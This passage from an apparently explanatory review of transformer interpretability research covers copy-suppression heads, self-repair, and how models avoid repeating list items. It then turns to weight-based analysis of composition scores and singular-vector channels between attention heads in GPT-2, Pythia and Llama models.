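A head that merely matched identical tokens could also pass this second test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into scores. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test with the query set to a token's representation as an input, and the match was much weaker. Head 10.7 therefore seems to respond more to a token that the model is predicting than to one it has just read.

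### How much of the head's effect this explains

Even if the weights allow copy suppression, the head could mostly do something else. To estimate how much of the head's behavior is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From the output they kept, they then removed everything except the part that lowers the attended token's own score.

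They compared predictions with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence from the normal model when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average divergence when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes other than the negative of the attended token.

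Part of that shortfall arises because the head also suppresses tokens related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not in first place. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The 76.9% figure depends on the metric, however. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely, but a head can change the loss by changing the probability of one of those tokens. When the effect was measured by the absolute change in loss on each prediction, the same procedure explained only 45%. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the procedure also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, so a score of 50% is closer to ordinary than strong.

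The query is the least understood part. The procedure keeps tokens that the model is predicting, but does not change the head's query. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention using only the output direction of each candidate token, they recovered 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. So head 10.7 attends to words that the model is predicting, but it finds them partly through another signal in the residual stream that the researchers could not identify.

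### Self-repair

Copy suppression helps explain why the IOI circuit seemed to keep working after researchers ablated its three main mover heads. Suppose the movers add 10 to the score for "Mary" and the negative heads, responding to that prediction, subtract 4, for a net gain of 6. If a researcher ablates the movers, the negative heads have no prediction to suppress and stop subtracting. The score falls by only 6, so the movers look less important than they are.

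Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. To measure it, McDougall and colleagues ablated the mover heads and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied 39% of the total rise. The researchers also replaced the movers' input to the two negative heads with activations from prompts with unrelated names. These heads then gave IO and S1 almost equal attention, which supports the idea that their preference for IO comes from the movers.

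By contrast, the backup heads found by Wang and colleagues attend less to a name once a mover head has copied it, so removing the mover makes them attend to that name more and copy it themselves. Their response depends little on the name's output direction, so copy suppression does not explain their behavior.

Self-repair can also happen between the two negative heads. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the unwanted word is still a strong prediction when layer 11 begins, so head 11.10 can attend to it and lower its score. McDougall and colleagues tested this by leaving head 10.7's direct effect on the scores in place while hiding its output from all later components. Head 11.10 should then suppress a word that 10.7 has already suppressed, and the loss did rise. Letting 11.10 see 10.7's output again cut the rise by about half but hardly changed the KL divergence, so the evidence for this interaction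 is mixed.

These results come from one model, but self-repair is common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer often compensated. This happened in models trained without dropout, which counts against the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that dropout causes the redundancy. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely, a form of output suppression that doesn't depend on the token having appeared in the context.

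Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families, using the full range of training text. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They identified the final layer normalisation as one cause. Removing a head's output can shrink the final vector, and normalisation then scales up what is left. This can happen without any other component responding, so a small drop after ablation isn't by itself evidence of a backup head.

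### Copy suppression in other models

The evidence for copy suppression outside GPT-2 small is thinner. McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative heads on IOI. They found weaker cases in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices for reading tokens and scoring them. Across models, heads that suppressed the name on IOI also tended to be "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of B after a sequence A B … A, so a head that looks specialized for names may have a much more general function.

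McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in their post about the project, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, that they found no head as clean as 10.7 in a larger model. However, they kept finding heads in Llama models whose weights tend to write the negative of what they attend to.

Campregher, in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, examined heads that favor a fact learned in training over a false statement in the prompt. These heads might detect that the statement is false, or they might lower the score of anything copied from the prompt. The results point to the second explanation, because strengthening the heads could also inhibit correct facts. If the test prompts contain only false statements, lowering the score of all copied text looks like fact-checking.

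*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which copy suppression doesn't require access to an earlier prediction. Two heads in the same layer attend to the same tokens, and one copies while the other suppresses. Because they work in parallel, the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output and can't be correcting its mistakes. Instead, it appears to make small adjustments to the dominant copying head.

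It is still unclear why language models learn negative heads. One theory is that they hold back overconfident predictions. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated, but this could be a side effect. Another theory is that they form to counteract crude copying by earlier heads. This would fit with *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which found that suppression of a repeated name develops later in training than copying.

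### Listing three answers without repeating one

Head 10.7 mostly corrects bad guesses. Lists are a harder case, because the items already given were correct answers. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists three cities in China, it writes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. At the third step, Beijing is still a good answer except that it is already on the list.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, set out two ways a model could handle this. It could steer attention, as in the IOI circuit, so that later heads never promote the cities it has already named. Or it could promote every city it knows for the country and then lower the scores of the ones already listed, as in copy suppression. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three kinds of question and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct:

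| Question | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 122 of 168 (72.6%) | 116 of 168 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 261 of 2,077 (12.6%) | 206 of 2,077 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 1,285 of 8,790 (14.6%) | 965 of 8,790 (11.0%) |

Yan and Jia attribute the low accuracy on songs and films to obscure artists and actors, outdated reference lists and title matching so strict that a film title without its subtitle counted as wrong. Of the song and film lists, the analysis covers only the 10 to 15% that passed, and it can't show what happens when a model repeats itself.

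The researchers first applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and MLP at the last position, just before the model names an answer. In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the score of the subject, such as "China". The MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any already given. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the scores of answers already given.

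### Token Lens and attention knockout

The output of a whole attention layer mixes information from every token in the prompt, so it doesn't show which tokens caused the suppression. Yan and Jia separated them with a method they call Token Lens. A head's output is a sum with one term for each position it attends to, so one can keep the terms for a chosen set of tokens *T* and drop the rest. Adding these up over all heads *h* in a layer gives

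$$a_T = \sum_h \sum_{j \in T} A^{h}_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)^{h}\,x_j$$

where *i* is the last position. Decoding $a_T$ into scores shows which words the layer promotes or suppresses because of the tokens in *T*. If *T* is "Beijing" and the decoded score for "Beijing" is negative, attention to the word is lowering its own score.

MLPs don't attend to other positions, so this decomposition doesn't apply to them. The researchers used attention knockout instead. They set the attention from the last position to the chosen tokens to zero in every head and layer, ran the model again, and decoded the MLP outputs from both runs. They then subtracted the knockout run's scores from the original run's. A negative difference for "Beijing" means that the MLPs lower its score more when the last position can attend to the chosen tokens.

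With *T* set to the earlier answers, Token Lens gave those answers negative scores in the final layers. The knockout differences for the same answers were also negative from about layer 27. Yan and Jia conclude that attention starts the suppression and the MLPs amplify it. Attention also promoted the subject, "China", in the middle layers and then suppressed it from about layer 28, presumably because "China" isn't a city.

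Knocking out attention to the first answer before the model had generated the second and third also reduced the MLPs' promotion of those two answers. An earlier city therefore helps the model produce new ones while its own score goes down.

### Why the list results favor output suppression

If the models avoided repeating answers only by steering attention, the later steps should not strongly promote answers already given. The MLPs promoted those answers anyway, and the scores fell only afterwards. The Token Lens result also resembles what head 10.7 does, since attention to an earlier answer directly lowers that answer's score. An inhibition signal would not have to look like a negative prediction, because it works by changing another head's query.

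That last point also limits the evidence, because the logit lens could easily miss a steering signal in the same layers. From layer 28 onward, attention from the last position to itself raised the scores of all three answers, most of all the one due next. Suppression already present in the residual stream could produce that ranking, and so could heads that some other signal has redirected. Yan and Jia did not hold the later heads' attention fixed to test which explanation is right.

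Token Lens also adds up all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't identify a counterpart of head 10.7. Some heads could be promoting the old answers while others suppress them more strongly.

Knockout has a different problem. It removes everything the last position gets from the chosen tokens, in every layer at once, including any help with recalling new answers and any signal that guides later attention. The MLPs may therefore be amplifying a negative score or responding to something else from those tokens. There are signs of self-repair here too. Yan and Jia found that blocking the last position's attention to itself made the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers even more, and they interpret this as a backup mechanism like the one in the IOI circuit.

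They also added noise to the prompt tokens of the subject or of the earlier answers, then restored one internal activation at a time. At its peak, restoration recovered about 0.55 or more of the probability of the right answer. The earlier answers clearly affect the prediction, but the test does not show whether they do so by steering attention or by lowering scores. The results also come from only one prompt template per model and dataset.

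Taken together, this makes promote-then-suppress the better-supported account of list answers in these two models. It remains possible that some steering happens alongside it.

### When the repeated word is the right one

A model that always suppressed earlier words would fail on sentences that call for repetition. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) studied one such case in *France or Spain or Germany or France*. Suppose a text first says that Mary will either study philosophy in France or Spain, or study mathematics in Germany or France. The sentence "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or" can then naturally end with "France", because each mention of France belongs to a different plan. If the text instead simply lists the three countries and adds "but especially France", the same repetition sounds redundant.

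People given the first kind of context repeated the word 72.3% of the time, compared with 28.2% after the plain list. The researchers then tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters repeated the word in the first kind of context and avoided it after the plain list. The smallest model, Pythia 70M, copied the most recent country even after the plain list.

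The models evidently distinguish the two mentions of France. Boguraev and colleagues took the activation at either "France" from one run and inserted it at an ambiguous "France" in another. The model's next words shifted towards the subject of study associated with the inserted mention.

They also looked at the nine induction heads in Llama2-7B that matter most for copying. In the context that calls for repetition, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the first sentence. After the plain list, they did not. This suggests that the model avoids repetition on this task at least partly because it copies less, which leaves less for a negative head to correct. The researchers measured the heads' attention without ablating them, so the link to the output is a correlation. They did not examine negative heads.

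The models were also sensitive to word order in a way the human data did not show. Both the repetition and the induction heads' attention were weaker when the first sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France". One would expect this more from heads that match surface patterns than from a model that has worked out which countries are possible.

### When the prompt forbids a word

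A prompt that bans a concept, such as "Do not mention white bear," also puts the forbidden words in the context. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such a ban makes the concept more active inside the model, by analogy with the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. They used 17 concepts and mainly Llama-3.1-8B.

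The researchers trained linear probes, classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. In Llama, the average probe score was 0.138 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.553 when it banned the concept by describing it without naming it, and 0.772 when it asked for the concept. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. A banned concept was therefore still detectable, but less so than a requested one, and the researchers did not find a consistent rebound of the kind reported in people.

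The effect on the text was small. Outputs under a direct ban had an average semantic similarity to the forbidden concept of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for prompts that never mentioned it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23). Outputs under a ban on something unrelated averaged 0.297, so compared with those, banning the concept itself moved the text slightly away from it. Outputs averaged 0.395 when the prompt asked for the concept to be included.

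Ramnauth and Scassellati report that no output under a ban named the forbidden concept, while 10.0% did so when the prompt left it out. The zero may overstate how well the bans worked, because the method excludes outputs that break the ban. The direct-ban condition has 375 outputs, while the conditions without a ban have 408. If the missing 33 were all violations, the failure rate would be about 8%.

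The study found some heads that could be involved in the avoidance. One of them, head 14.4 of Llama-3.1-8B, gave the concept's tokens 0.068 more of its attention under a ban than under a request. Attending to a word to lower its score is the second step of copy suppression, but a head could attend to the forbidden word for many other reasons. The researchers did not decode what the head writes or ablate it, so its effect on the word's score is unknown.

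## Weight analysis: finding the channel between two heads

Patching and ablation results depend on the prompts a researcher chooses, but a trained model's weights are the same for every prompt. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues searched the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model, for the directions that connect one head to another. They started with pairs of heads already linked by patching, so they knew where to expect a connection.

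### The composition score

Merullo and colleagues started from the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It uses the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the earlier head writes with matrix *W* and the later head reads with matrix *R*, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

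*W* is always the earlier head's OV matrix. *R* is the later head's OV matrix for value composition, its QK matrix for key composition, and the transpose of its QK matrix for query composition, because the query enters that matrix on the opposite side from the key. Dividing by the two norms cancels the heads' overall strength and keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes.

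Two unrelated heads still overlap slightly by chance. Wang proves that randomly rotating either head's directions gives an average squared score of exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, this average is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

The score has no sign, so it can't distinguish a signal that raises a later head's attention from one that lowers it. It also can't show whether the earlier head ever writes along the shared direction on real text, or whether it does so at a position where the later head will use it.

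In the small attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the score picked out the link from a previous-token head to the induction heads. Their first plot was distorted by a bug, and the corrected one shows this link along with some weaker ones, so composition in that model was less limited than they first reported. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found the scores mostly uninterpretable. Pairs of heads with a known connection did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

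They cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) as earlier work that met the same difficulty. That paper also describes wiring that would make any pairwise score harder to interpret, because when several earlier heads can do the same job for one later head, no single pair has to stand out. In the small model studied there, three previous-token heads fed the induction heads of the next layer, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance.

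### Why a real connection can score low

Suppose a head writes along two perpendicular directions, with strength 10 along the first and strength 1 along the second. A later head reads only the second direction, with a gain of 1. The product *RW* then has norm 1, *R* has norm 1, and *W* has norm $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$, so

$$C = \frac{1}{1 \times 10.05} \approx 0.10$$

The later head receives everything the earlier head writes along the second direction, yet the score is only 0.10. Scoring the two directions separately gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which describes the connection correctly.

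Wang's formula for the score explains the difference:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its output direction $\ell$, $p_k$ is the corresponding share for the reader's input direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. The squared score is a weighted average of how well each pair of directions lines up. In the example, the direction that matters has a weight of only 1/101.

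In GPT-2 small, a signal that uses only one of up to 64 directions on each side can contribute very little to the average. All the other pairs of directions add their own small overlaps, whether or not the two heads communicate.

### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues put the rank-1 components of a head's OV matrix into the composition score one at a time. For component *k*, with gain $s_k$, read direction $v_k$ and output direction $u_k$, the gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

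$$C_k = \frac{\|R\,s_k u_k v_k^T\|_F}{\|R\|_F\, s_k} = \frac{\|R\,u_k\|}{\|R\|_F}$$

Only the component's output direction is left, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one. This makes weak signals visible, but a component with almost no gain could also score high while contributing almost nothing to the stream. A high score shows that two directions line up, but other evidence is needed to show that the head uses them.

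Even a perfectly aligned component rarely scores near 1, because the calculation still uses the reading head's whole matrix. If head 9.9 read 64 directions equally strongly, a component that matched one of them exactly would score $\sqrt{1/64} = 0.125$. The absolute score therefore means little, so the researchers compared each component's score with those of the others in the same head.

### The inhibition channel

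Component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6 when tested against mover head 9.9. The highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Each of the other three inhibition heads also had one component that scored well above the rest, including component 6 in head 7.9 and component 1 in head 8.10.

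Components 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 rank seventh, third and second by gain within their heads. A whole-matrix score gives most weight to the strongest components, so it would tend to miss these three, as it missed the second direction in the worked example.

The study reports these scores for only one mover head, though the researchers say the choice of mover made little difference. Removing one of the high-scoring components usually weakened head 9.9's preference for the right name, so the alignment in the weights has some effect on behavior.

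The original IOI study could not determine what form the inhibition heads' position signal takes in the residual stream. The component scores suggest that each inhibition head passes most of this signal through a one-dimensional subspace.

### The duplicate-token channel

The same method found a link one step earlier in the IOI circuit, from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the values of the inhibition heads. Components 1 and 2 of head 3.0 scored far higher against component 7.9.6 than its other components did.

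With one component on each side, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the writer's output direction and the reader's read direction. The two output directions of head 3.0 are perpendicular, so the read direction of 7.9.6 must lie partly along each of them, and the channel is a plane.

To see what this plane represents, Merullo and colleagues gave the model long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted. Activations along the two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Random sequences have no names or grammar, so the plane seems to encode repetition in general, which fits the earlier finding that head 3.0 attends to repeats in random text.

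The weights thus form a path from the plane where head 3.0 writes, through component 7.9.6, to a line that head 9.9 reads into its query.

### Recovering the circuit from one component

Researchers can use one component of a known pathway to search for the rest. Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6 and scored every earlier head by how well its output lines up with the component's read direction, and every later head by how well it reads the component's output. This recovered much of the 26-head IOI circuit, and the circuit's heads stood out more clearly than when the researchers used the whole OV matrix of head 7.9.

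This analysis relied on prior knowledge of the circuit. The researchers started from an inhibition component they already knew was important and judged by eye whether the right heads stood out. They did not report how many heads outside the circuit scored as high as the heads in it, which one would need to know to use the method on an unfamiliar model. The scores also don't show what any head does. The researchers recognized the inhibition and mover heads because earlier patching had identified them.

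### No clear channel into the induction head

The weight analysis gave a negative result for the third kind of composition. Patching had linked previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5, but no component of head 4.11 composed with head 5.5 noticeably more strongly than the others.

The researchers don't explain why, but part of the reason may be how much information the signal carries. An inhibition head has to indicate one of two positions, which fits on a line, and a duplicate-token head has to indicate whether a word has appeared before. A previous-token head has to indicate to the induction head which of about 50,000 tokens came before. That probably takes many directions, and if they all matter about equally, none would stand out. The decomposition would then work well for simple signals and poorly for complex ones, whether or not the connection is important.

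### Head 8.3, a connection found from the weights

Every link so far was already known from patching. To test whether the method could find new ones, Merullo and colleagues looked for other heads that might control the attention of mover head 9.9. They compared the highest-scoring component of each head in layers 0 to 8.

Four heads stood out that earlier circuit studies had not connected to copying. The best components of these heads were 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score in the model, above all components of the inhibition heads. When the researchers ran the model on web text, head 8.3 often attended to a word in the context that could plausibly come next.

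Several tests narrowed down its role:

- **Copying.** The researchers decoded the head's output to see whether its top token was the one it attended to. This happened 0% of the time for head 8.3 and 100% of the time for mover head 9.9, so head 8.3 does not copy words into the prediction itself.
- **Inhibition.** Removing component 8.3.0 lowered head 9.9's inhibition score on IOI (its attention to IO minus its attention to S1) by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 therefore does not seem to work as an inhibition head on that task.
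- **Relevance.** In sentences such as "I see the pork. I am eating", head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention. When the verb did not fit the noun, as in "I am drinking", the figure was about 5%. The test used 84 pairs of this kind.

These results suggest that head 8.3 attends to words that fit the current context and makes the mover head attend to them too, which would make it roughly the opposite of an inhibition head. If so, shifting the residual stream along the output direction of 8.3.0 should make head 9.9 attend more to whichever word head 8.3 attends to.

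The experiment supported this only weakly. When the researchers added the output vector, scaled by −1,000, head 9.9's average attention to the word rose from 9% to 12%, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. The minus sign has no special meaning because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The scaling factor was also ten times the largest they used to steer the inhibition components on a list task, so some of the change may come from a large disturbance to the model.

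The researchers suggest one reason for the inconsistency. In a phrase such as "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to the last word, but a mover head about to copy the whole phrase would have to start with "the", so the test would count the right behavior as a failure. They had no fair way to handle such cases and left the interaction for further study. The weight analysis identified a head worth examining, but that head's effect on head 9.9 is still uncertain.

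### Why singular vectors might match what the model represents

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, even a random one, so the existence of these components is not evidence that the model uses them. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, but the model may not store information in perpendicular directions. When two components have equal gains, their directions are partly arbitrary, because any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would work equally well.

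*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when this alignment should be expected. The paper defines a feature as a direction that consistently represents some property of a token and plays a role in the model's computation. Researchers can't observe features directly in a real language model, so the paper uses a toy model in which they can.

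In the toy model, each token is a sum of feature vectors. Each feature is present at random, with a strength between 0 and 1. During training, the model must arrange the feature vectors so that it can recover the strengths from the sum, and at the same time learn a QK matrix that gives high attention when one chosen feature is in the query token and another is in the key token.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the researchers added a head that had to match feature 0 in the query with feature 1 in the key, the trained QK matrix had a single large singular value. The two singular vectors for that value lined up with features 0 and 1, and the other features became perpendicular to those two.

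The alignment happens because the QK matrix has to turn feature 1 into a vector that gives a large result against feature 0 and a small one against every other feature. This pulls the vector towards feature 0, and the same argument applies in the other direction. Franco and colleagues prove that if the head cares about only one pair of features, *x* in the query and *y* in the key, the trained matrix has rank 1 and its singular vectors are

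$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x \qquad \text{and} \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features on each side spread through the space. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these matrices have no effect on the directions and the singular vectors match the features exactly. If the features crowd into some directions more than others, the singular vectors tilt away from them.

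The features of real models do crowd together. The researchers estimated how much they do so in GPT-2, then imposed a similar unevenness on the toy model. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, even close to the most uneven layer. That is far above chance, but a similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular vector may be only a rough copy of the feature.

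Alignment also held for several features at once. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of varying importance, each pair had its own component, and the gains followed the order of importance. When the head had to track more features than it had dimensions, some features overlapped, but most singular vectors still aligned with one feature.

### A test in real models

The toy model leads to a prediction that one can check in a real one. Franco and colleagues split a head's attention score into one term per component of its QK matrix:

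$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k s_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

If the components match features, and the two tokens share only a few relevant features, a few terms should account for most of the score. Because softmax responds to differences between scores, the researchers applied the split to the gap between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens.

In the IOI circuit heads of Pythia-160M, a 2023 model, one to four components were usually enough to account for the gap by the end of training. Most heads in GPT-2 also needed few components on 128 IOI prompts, though some heads in both models needed more.

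A matrix with a few very large gains would produce a similar pattern whatever its directions meant. To rule this out, the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the gains, and the concentration disappeared. Many of the largest terms also came from components with some of the smallest gains, which again suggests that a component's gain is a poor guide to its importance.

The component count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full gap. Because terms can be negative, large positive and negative terms can cancel, so the count can be small even when many components are active. The main result does not depend on this count, because the rotation test used a measure based on the absolute size of every term.

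The theorems and tests concern only the QK matrix, but the inhibition and duplicate-token channels came from OV matrices. Training plausibly also aligns an earlier head's output directions with the features a later head reads, but Franco and colleagues did not prove or test this.

### Several functions in one head

Studying components would be more useful than studying whole heads if a single head did several unrelated jobs. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 small. They decomposed every head's QK and OV matrices and the MLP weights, and gave each component a mask value between 0 and 1. They trained these values to keep the model's predictions close to the original while turning off as many components as possible.

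| Task | Components kept | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 77% |
| Choosing a pronoun that fits a name | 3.2% | 86% |
| Choosing a later year than one in the prompt | 4.8% | 33% |

The remaining components did better than the same number chosen at random or by largest gain. Heads from the known IOI circuit had several strongly active components, while heads outside it had almost none. But the reduced model's accuracy on IOI was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model on the same measure, and on the third task it usually gave a different answer from the full model.

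Ahmad and colleagues then examined mover head 9.6. Its seventh component separated names from actions, with an average activation of +3.52 for words like "Mary" and −4.44 for words like "went". Its 28th component responded to names, more strongly at the first mention than at the second (5.22 and 2.07 for "Kevin" in one prompt). Its first component responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later tokens, and the researchers saw the same behavior in other heads.

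(These numbers start from 1 and come from matrices that include the model's bias terms, so they do not correspond to the component numbers in *Talking Heads*.)

If head 9.6 does all of these things, a whole-head composition score would average over all of them, including a response to the start of the text that has nothing to do with names. This helps explain why such scores are noisy. However, the researchers assumed that each singular vector corresponds to a function, and their dials could only strengthen or weaken those fixed directions. If a real function lay along a mixture of singular vectors, the method would spread it over several dials and could not find the mixture. They also acknowledge that matching the model's output does not establish what each direction causes.

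### Heads as gated channels

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to describe a head as a gate followed by a write. The decomposition splits the QK matrix into pairs of query and key directions. A pair contributes to the attention score only if the attending token's vector has a component along the query direction and the attended token's vector has one along the key direction.

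Suppose a pair of query and key directions has a gain of 5, the attending token measures 2 along the query direction, and the attended token measures 3 along the key direction. The pair then contributes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 to the attention score, before the usual division. If the attended token measures 0 along the key direction, the pair contributes 0, even if the token measures high along another pair's key direction. Once the head attends to a token, the read directions of the OV matrix determine how much the head writes.

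To find out what these directions respond to, the researchers had a language model describe the text that activated each one, then checked how well the description predicted further activations. They did this for the top three query, key and value directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a 2024 model. In head 11.25, the second query direction responded to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. In a text about Halloween, the head attended from "pumpkin" back to the earlier "Halloween". The first pair of directions in the same head responded to phrases about places, so the head has more than one function.

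The descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1 in that example, against 0.143 for random guessing, but many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful, because the same technique can produce convincing descriptions of random directions. They offer an ablation as better evidence. Setting the gain of the festival pair to zero weakened the head's attention to the earlier Halloween words, as predicted. They show this for selected heads, which is not enough to tell how often it would hold.

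### The limit set by rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, so each head has one QK matrix for all positions. Pythia, Llama and many other recent models use rotary position embeddings instead. These rotate the query and the key by an amount that depends on where each token stands. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the score becomes

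$$(W_Q x_i)^T\, \text{Rot}(j-i)\,(W_K x_j)$$

before the usual division, where Rot is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The head now has a different QK matrix for every distance, so there is no single matrix to put into the composition score. Merullo and colleagues give this as the reason they could not compute query and key composition scores for such models. They suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, but did not try it.

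Value composition uses only OV matrices, which the rotation does not affect. In Pythia-160M, path patching first showed that an inhibition head, 6.6, influences a mover head, 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, most of the inhibition head's signal passes through one component, here 6.6.2. Weight analysis then showed that an induction head, 4.11, is strongly aligned with that component's read direction. The suppression happens through the link from the inhibition head to the mover head, and finding that link still required running the model.

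The rotation also complicates the gate description of Llama 3.2-1B. Cho and colleagues' formula for a head's output omits the rotation, so its matched pairs are exact only when a token attends to itself. Franco and colleagues included rotary embeddings in a version of their toy model, and singular vectors could still align with features there. The rotation is less of a problem for a single prompt, because the distance between any two tokens is known, so each pair of positions has one definite QK matrix.

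## Weight analysis: mapping every connection in a model

Merullo and colleagues started from links that patching had already found, whereas Wang scored every possible connection in a model before choosing a behavior to explain. The resulting map, from August 2026, covers seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It includes attention heads, individual MLP neurons, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores. GPT-2 small has about 630 million possible connections between these components, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

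### One score for every pair

Wang extends the composition score to any writer and any reader, and calls the result the coupling coefficient. As with two heads, the square of this coefficient is an average, weighted by gain, of the squared cosines between the writer's output directions and the reader's read directions.

Suppose a head puts 80% of its squared gain into one output direction and 20% into another. A neuron reads a single direction, which lies at 60 degrees to the first and at a right angle to the second. The squared cosines are 0.25 and 0, so

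$$C^2 = 0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.2$$

and the coupling coefficient is about 0.45. For two neurons, it is simply the absolute value of the cosine between their directions.

The calculation is fast because it never builds the 768-by-768 matrices. For key composition, the squared size of the product is

$$\|RW\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big(X^T (W_Q W_Q^T)\, X\, (W_V W_V^T)\big), \qquad X = W_K W_O$$

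where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head, $W_O$ and $W_V$ belong to the earlier one, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Every matrix in the trace is 64 by 64. The full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

### Telling a high score from a low one

The squared scores of randomly oriented pairs scatter around their chance average of 1/*d*, by an amount that depends on how evenly each side spreads its gain. Wang derives the exact standard deviation for each pair and reports how many standard deviations the real score lies from 1/*d*:

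$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\text{standard deviation of } C^2 \text{ under random rotation}}$$

A pair counts as above chance if *z* is 2 or higher and below chance if *z* is −2 or lower. In a randomly initialized GPT-2 small, about 2% of head pairs fall into each category, as expected.

A large *z* doesn't necessarily mean a strong connection. For one link from head 4.7 to inhibition head 8.10, *z* is 15.7, while two perpendicular heads with the same gains would have a *z* of −36. The squared score is therefore only about 1.4 times the chance level, and the coefficient is 0.043 compared with 0.036 by chance. When both heads have many directions, the squared score varies very little under random rotation, so even a small excess is many standard deviations above chance.

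### The census

The table gives the share of head pairs above and below chance in three of the seven models:

| Model | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% above, 34% below | 61% above, 27% below | 25% above, 65% below |
| Pythia-160M | 50% above, 27% below | 65% above, 16% below | 21% above, 63% below |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% above, 4% below | 50% above, 10% below | 31% above, 50% below |

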